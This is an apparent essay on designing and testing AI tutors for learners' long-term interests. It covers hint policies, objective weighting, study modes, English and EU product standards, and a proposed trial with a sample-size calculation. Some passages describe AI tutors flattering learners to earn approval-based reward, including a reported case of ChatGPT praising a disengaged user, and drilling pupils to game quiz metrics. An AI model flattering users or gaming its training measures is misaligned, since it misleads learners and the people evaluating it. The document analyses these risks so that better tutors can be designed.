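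In *Tools or crutches?*, Balzan, Angeli and colleagues (2026) suggest a procedure a school could follow before adopting a tutor. They treat autonomy as a budget that people and machines share, and they divide it into three kinds. Cognitive autonomy is control over one's own thinking, epistemic autonomy is the ability to judge knowledge for oneself, and political autonomy is the power to question and change the rules. The school lists the people and software involved and describes what each can decide. It then works out what would change with the AI, compares the two situations, and sets a policy.

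The program might free the girl from planning her practice but leave her less used to judging whether she has understood something. Her teacher might lose control over the order of topics, and nobody in the classroom could question the mastery threshold. Balzan and colleagues warn that losses like these can outweigh the gains. In their most extreme example, a programming student who takes a complete solution from a chatbot is "hardly a student anymore".

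The procedure usefully includes teachers and political autonomy, which most of the trials ignored. But Balzan and colleagues haven't tested it, and the budget has no common unit. They advise schools to describe autonomy in words instead of numbers. Two schools could agree on every gain and loss and still adopt opposite policies, because one cares more about efficient learning and the other about independent judgement.

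### Facts and values in the disagreement

The girl's father and teacher may disagree about facts when they argue about Thursday evening. A trial could estimate whether another half-hour of maths would raise her exam result, and by how much. Researchers could also test whether pupils who choose their own problems for a year get better at choosing. They could ask former pupils whether they regret the extra practice, although the practice itself may have influenced their answers.

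The father and teacher could accept all the results and still disagree about how many dull evenings a better grade is worth. Evidence also can't settle how well a child must choose before adults stop overruling her, since many adults choose badly and keep the right to do so.

The four accounts can support the same judgment of a particular design even if they differ on other questions. For example, all four count against a tutor that uses the threat of a lost streak to keep the girl practising skills she has already mastered. She wants to stop, and she would be unlikely to endorse the extra practice later. It adds little to her achievement, and it takes time from drawing without teaching her to plan her own work.

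## How to build and test a tutor for long-term interests

A developer who wants to serve the girl's long-term interests still has to choose which metric the tutor should optimize. That choice affects even small decisions, such as how the tutor responds when she gets stuck.

### Three hint policies

Suppose a developer has tried three tutoring policies with pupils practising fractions. The first is to show a full solution on request. The second is to give as many hints as the pupil asks for. The third is to wait for the pupil to make an attempt before helping, and to help less as the pupil improves. All the numbers in the table are invented. "Voluntary maths" is the maths pupils choose to do after they lose access to the tutor.

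| Policy | Correct answers in sessions | Return visits per week | Unaided score after two months | Voluntary maths after two months (minutes per week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 92% | 2.8 | 54% | 10 |
| Hints on request | 81% | 3.6 | 62% | 25 |
| Fading help | 70% | 2.5 | 70% | 15 |

A developer who maximized correct answers would choose full solutions, one who maximized return visits would choose hints on request, and one who maximized unaided scores would choose fading help. Pupils also do the most maths by choice with hints on request, but return visits are an unreliable substitute for measuring voluntary maths. If streak reminders raised visits under full solutions to four a week, a developer who counted visits would switch to full solutions, even though pupils do the least maths by choice under that policy.

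The obvious compromise is to add the two long-term measures together, with a weight *w* for each minute of voluntary maths:

value = unaided score + *w* × voluntary minutes

Hints on request then gets 62 + 25*w* and fading help gets 70 + 15*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.8. A developer should choose hints on request if they think an extra minute of voluntary maths is worth more than 0.8 points on the test, and fading help if they think it is worth less. The developer has to choose *w*, because a trial can only provide the figures in the table.

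Giving both measures equal weight in standard deviations makes the tutor's choice depend on how much pupils differ from one another, so it isn't neutral. If the standard deviations are 20 points and 30 minutes, a minute counts for 0.67 points and fading help scores higher. In a school where voluntary study varies less, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a minute counts for a full point and hints on request scores higher, even if each method produces the same results as in the first school.

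A developer could instead set a minimum unaided score, such as 60%, and then, among the policies that meet it, choose the one that leads learners to do the most voluntary maths. Somebody still has to pick the minimum, but a parent can dispute "60% without help" more easily than a weight of 0.8. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) also predicts "no silver bullet" for what to optimize and calls for educators to guide the trade-offs. Educators can do this only if they can see the trade-offs and change the objective.

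### Why long-term objectives are hard to train on

Long-term outcomes arrive late, which makes them hard to trace to individual hints. A pupil who gets ten hints in each of three weekly sessions will have had about 260 after two months, and her unaided score can't show which of them helped. Comparing whole tutoring policies across many pupils is easier, but the software may change before the results arrive. Lane warns that assumptions about what AI can do may be obsolete before researchers publish a paper based on them.

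A short quiz the following week, taken without the tutor, would give faster feedback. But a tutor trained to raise quiz scores might drill pupils on the kinds of problem in the quiz, and the scores would then stop predicting what pupils can do two months later. Developers would have to check quiz scores against later scores both before and after training.

Simulated students are faster still, but they can't get bored or resent being pushed. Tests of a model's knowledge of teaching are also a poor shortcut. Vanacore and colleagues cite research in which even the models that scored highest on a pedagogy test had difficulty interpreting real educational dialogue.

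A developer might try to fill the gap by asking pupils about their motivation and training the tutor to improve their answers. The tutor could then earn its reward by praising pupils. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, the educator Leon Furze (2025) describes asking the chatbot "what's the point?" and saying he had to go to the bathroom. It replied that strong literature students ask such deep questions. One conversation can't show why the model flattered him, but training on learners' approval would encourage flattery. Motivation questionnaires are safer for evaluating a tutor if developers keep the answers out of its training.

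OpenAI plans to use long-term measures to both build and test tutors. Its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, analyses students' conversations for signs of persistence, planning and "autonomous motivation". OpenAI defines this last term as how far learners shape their own studies instead of being directed by the model, but in self-determination theory it refers to a student's reasons for studying. A student who plans every session because she is afraid of failing could therefore score high on OpenAI's measure, while one who gladly follows a tutor's plan could score low. A tutor trained on this measure might push decisions onto students who would prefer a recommendation.

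Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is reasonable, but exam scores alone would miss much of what matters. Independent researchers could reduce the conflict of interest by setting the measures in advance and collecting some of the data outside ChatGPT.

### Help that fades

Good human tutors vary how much they help. In the research that Vanacore and colleagues review, expert tutors often start with an indirect cue, such as "what else?", and give more direct help when a student reaches an impasse. Help therefore increases within a problem, but fading reduces it across problems, so a student who needed three hints on Monday might get one on Friday and none the following week.

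The evidence for withholding immediate answers is fairly good, because the guarded chatbot in Turkey removed at least part of the harm that the open one caused. The evidence for gradually withdrawing an AI tutor's help is less direct. Liu, Christian and colleagues compare a good tutor to a mentor who notices that a student has come to rely on her and stops solving the problems for him. They think surface-level changes won't make AI systems behave this way. But they removed the chatbot suddenly in their experiments, so the results don't show what would have happened if it had helped a little less with each problem.

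A tutor can also prompt students to plan and check their work. Lane cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which such prompts restored some of the self-regulation that students tend to lose when they use AI. But students may stop planning when the prompts stop, and Lane treats whether the benefit lasts as an open question. A developer could test this by gradually removing the prompts and seeing whether students keep planning and checking their work.

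### Estimates that students can dispute

Shared control has some experimental support in middle-school algebra, but it only lets a student choose tasks, not question the estimates of her knowledge that the tutor uses to select them. Open learner models let her inspect and challenge those estimates, and in some versions negotiate them with the tutor. Lane describes these models as a long-standing line of research by Susan Bull, Judy Kay and others.

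Suppose the fractions student makes a careless mistake, and the tutor's estimate of her mastery falls from 0.93 to 0.68. She opens the record and says that she knew how to do the problem. The tutor could offer her one more problem without hints, so that her objection can change the estimate, but only if she shows that she has the skill. With the probabilities used earlier for Bayesian knowledge tracing, a correct answer would raise the estimate to about 0.92. The exchange would also give her practice in judging her own knowledge.

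Lane says that open learner models, which show learners the tutor's estimates of their skills, promote self-regulation, but he gives no trial results. They could also backfire, since some pupils who saw forecasts of how their skill bars would change avoided problems that might lower the bars. A record that learners open when they want to question a decision may put less pressure on them than a progress ring beside every exercise.

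### Negotiated tasks and bypass-aware tutors

Lane would let students negotiate the task itself. The teacher specifies what they have to learn, and each student works out a suitable project with the AI. In his example, one student learning to code designs a puzzle game while another builds a sports simulation. The fractions student, who would rather be drawing, might design a poster whose panels take up 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12 of the width. She would have to add fractions with different denominators to check that they fit.

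This could ease the conflict between her maths and her sketchbook, and explaining what she wants to learn would give her practice in planning. But she might negotiate a poster with four equal panels and so avoid the difficult part. Lane acknowledges that productive negotiation is hard to distinguish from avoidance. He describes a system researchers could build but doesn't report a test of it.

Lane also proposes a tutor that responds when students seem to have got an answer elsewhere. Signs might include a large block of pasted text or a sudden jump in quality. The tutor would ask the student to explain the reasoning, or offer to work through a similar problem together. He admits that a determined student could retype a chatbot's steps at a believable speed, so he doesn't expect detection to solve the problem.

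The tutor could also show a student how her work with help compares with her work alone. This would help someone who thinks she understands fractions because she gets them right with hints. Lane suggests that the comparison might appear on report cards, but keeping it private would put less pressure on the student.

### A record co-written by the student

*Who Designs the Designer?* goes further by letting students help write what a system records about how they learn. A student might say that her writing is getting weaker with AI and she wants to find out whether she drafts better by hand. The system proposes a plan, which she can accept, change or reject. It can also point out a pattern in her submitted work, but it may not infer her state of mind from typing speed or other traces she can't see. She can read, revise or revoke the record at any time, and she and the system prune it about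 once a year.

Azimi gives students more say than Lane does over how the software describes them, but less say over content because the instructor's goals aren't negotiable.

Azimi hasn't tested the design and lists five questions for research. One is whether co-authorship changes what the system does or only makes students feel in control while the defaults still determine its behavior. Another is whether very effective private tutoring would make students worse at learning together. Azimi would reject the whole framework if it didn't produce better learning outcomes than software that adapts only content. That standard seems too strict for a design meant to increase students' control, because a system that taught equally well and made students better at directing their own studies would be an improvement.

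The closest evidence in the paper comes from PAGE, a different kind of system that adapts content to students' personalities and emotions. In a quasi-experiment with 200 students, PAGE raised task completion by 22% and study time by 34%. Those figures measure engagement, and the students did not help write PAGE's record of them.

### What study modes do

The largest AI companies have added learning modes to their general chatbots. OpenAI introduced study mode in July 2025, and Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini. Anthropic launched Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*.

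Study mode uses guiding questions, step-by-step support and knowledge checks. It runs on instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes extra features that have been available since August 2026 on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can direct them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which study mode is on by default.

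Students can easily leave ChatGPT's study mode. At its launch, they could switch to ordinary ChatGPT at any time, and OpenAI gave parents and administrators no way to stop them. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the teen version and published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. It reported that teenagers can skip the tutoring with a "Show me the answer" option, and can leave Study Hours set by a parent by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it reviews, but says it has full editorial independence.

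An easy exit supports autonomy in some ways. A student who already understands a problem may want to check an answer without going through five questions first, and if he can leave, staying is more clearly his own choice. But a student who sets Study Hours on Sunday because he knows he will be tempted on Thursday gets little help from a restriction he can delete in a second.

### How the companies evaluate them

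OpenAI tested study mode in a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. In microeconomics, students with access scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. Because the control group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off, the trial compared AI with no AI. It can't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, which is what someone deciding whether to leave study mode on needs to know.

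OpenAI has since told reporters about positive results from several randomized trials but declined to give figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports that in another experiment, with over 1,000 students, ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved students' work on a university assignment in complementary ways. The students with ChatGPT had it while they worked, so we can't tell from their assignments what they could do without it.

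Google Cloud reports that evaluators preferred Google's LearnLM models for their teaching quality, but coders also liked the teaching of the pressured teachers in Flink and colleagues' study. Google and Fab AI's trial in Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), is stronger evidence. Teachers in half of 48 maths classes used Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Access to Guided Learning raised maths results by 0.258 SD (p = 0.029). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

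Maths scores and preferences can't show whether students become more self-directed. OpenAI's study in Estonia may help, since it follows nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months and includes measures of persistence and planning. Researchers should also measure what students do outside the chatbot. In the Maryland trial, the largest change was a fall in participation on the ordinary course website, which a company studying only its own conversations would have missed.

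### Product rules in England and the EU

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets unusually specific standards on manipulation and dependence for AI products used in England's schools. Under these standards, tutors should not flatter pupils, motivate them through guilt or fear, threaten them with losses, or prolong use for engagement or revenue. A generative AI tutor that told a pupil how sad it would be to lose a streak would probably break at least one of these rules.

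The standards also address the loss of practice. Tutors should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some extra effort or require a teacher's approval. A "Show me the answer" button that worked before any attempt would conflict with the standards, although OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens is for learning outside the classroom.

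Some of the standards may reduce autonomy. They call for products to report to teachers how long each pupil uses them and how often pupils ask the software to do their thinking. This could help a teacher notice a child who has become dependent, but pupils may feel watched. The standards also call for default time limits that pupils can't bypass. These would prevent products from keeping a bored child online, but they would also interrupt a child who is absorbed in a problem and wants to finish it. Teachers can override the limits if they record a reason.

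The department permits low-stakes rewards, such as a completion badge. The laboratory experiments on rewards give some reason for caution. Vanacore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human tutoring improved social skills, behaviour and engagement most when programs didn't use rewards.

The standards' most useful rule for long-term interests may be a less prominent one, under which developers should publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. Such a plan could reveal that a company judges its tutor by minutes of use, although the standards don't explicitly require the company to disclose the algorithm's objective.

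These standards are guidance, and their effect depends on whether schools refuse products that fall short. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* explains that the university is working with the department to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice. Developers may reasonably disagree about what counts as a genuine attempt.

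The EU's AI Act is broader. It classes certain educational uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a student's learning, which could cover many adaptive platforms. Azimi notes that high-risk systems must meet requirements for conformity assessment, human oversight and transparency. The Act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A nightly message that makes a child feel slightly guilty would probably not reach that threshold. Azimi argues that the Act does not address systems that build up a profile of a student over many years.

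### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the worry directly by randomly assigning pupils to versions of a tutor that have the same exercises, language model and screen but different objectives. One version might choose hints to maximize correct answers during sessions, another return visits, and a third scores on an unaided quiz a week later. To find the best policy for each objective, researchers could first run a pilot that varies hints at random.

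The pupils would use their version for a school year, and researchers would follow them for several months after it ended.

| Time | Measurement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| During the year | Records of the tutor's hints and messages | To check that the objective changes the tutor's behaviour |
| Midway | Confidential questions about pressure and choice | To find out whether pupils feel controlled |
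| Four months after the tutor's removal | Time spent on maths in a free period, with other activities available | To measure remaining interest |
| Four months after the tutor's removal | A paper test | To measure unaided performance |
| Four months after the tutor's removal | An hour to prepare for a second test, using any of 40 problems | To observe how pupils plan, choose and check their work |

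The free period should have no rings, marks or rewards, so that researchers don't mistake value capture for interest. The preparation task would measure self-regulation through behaviour, not just through a questionnaire. Lane argues that researchers should track voluntary engagement alongside learning gains, and study students in settings where they can bypass the work. Pupils in this trial should therefore keep their usual access to other chatbots at home.

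If pupils whose tutor maximized correct answers felt more controlled and later chose less maths, it would be much more plausible that optimizing this metric reduces interest by making pupils feel controlled. If they did worse when working alone but chose just as much maths, missed practice would be a better explanation than feeling controlled.

The results from Turkey make it hard to justify giving children unrestricted answers for a year. Every version of the tutor could require pupils to attempt a problem before seeing the solution. But this would make the versions more alike, so the differences between groups would probably be smaller and the trial would need more pupils.

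### How many learners it would need

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two versions with 80% power. If the true difference is 0.2, they would then have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With *n* learners in each arm (a group that gets one version), the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Significance at the usual 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that point, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total:

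0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

That makes about 390 learners per arm if researchers assign them individually and their results are independent. If researchers assign whole classes, each extra pupil adds less information, as in the Maryland trial. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in results that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 pupils, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

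design effect = 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

392 × 4.6 ≈ 1,800

Each arm would then need about 1,800 pupils in 72 classes, and three versions would need about 5,400 pupils. A class of 25 provides only as much information as five or six independent pupils.

Google's trial had 24 classes per arm and 1,637 pupils at the end, according to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. The published result implies a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was roughly a third of a standard deviation or larger.

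Assigning pupils individually within classes would be much cheaper, and software makes this easy. But pupils sitting together might compare versions, and a teacher might treat the whole class differently because some pupils keep getting reminders. Assigning whole classes mostly avoids these problems. Researchers could use fewer classes by accounting for pupils' earlier scores, but they would need more classes to allow for pupils who leave. Comparing each of the three versions with the others at a stricter significance threshold would require about a third more classes.

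The largest companies and school systems could run a trial of this size. OpenAI's study in Estonia has more than three times as many students as a trial of the three versions would need, though researchers would have to assign the objectives at random to answer this question.
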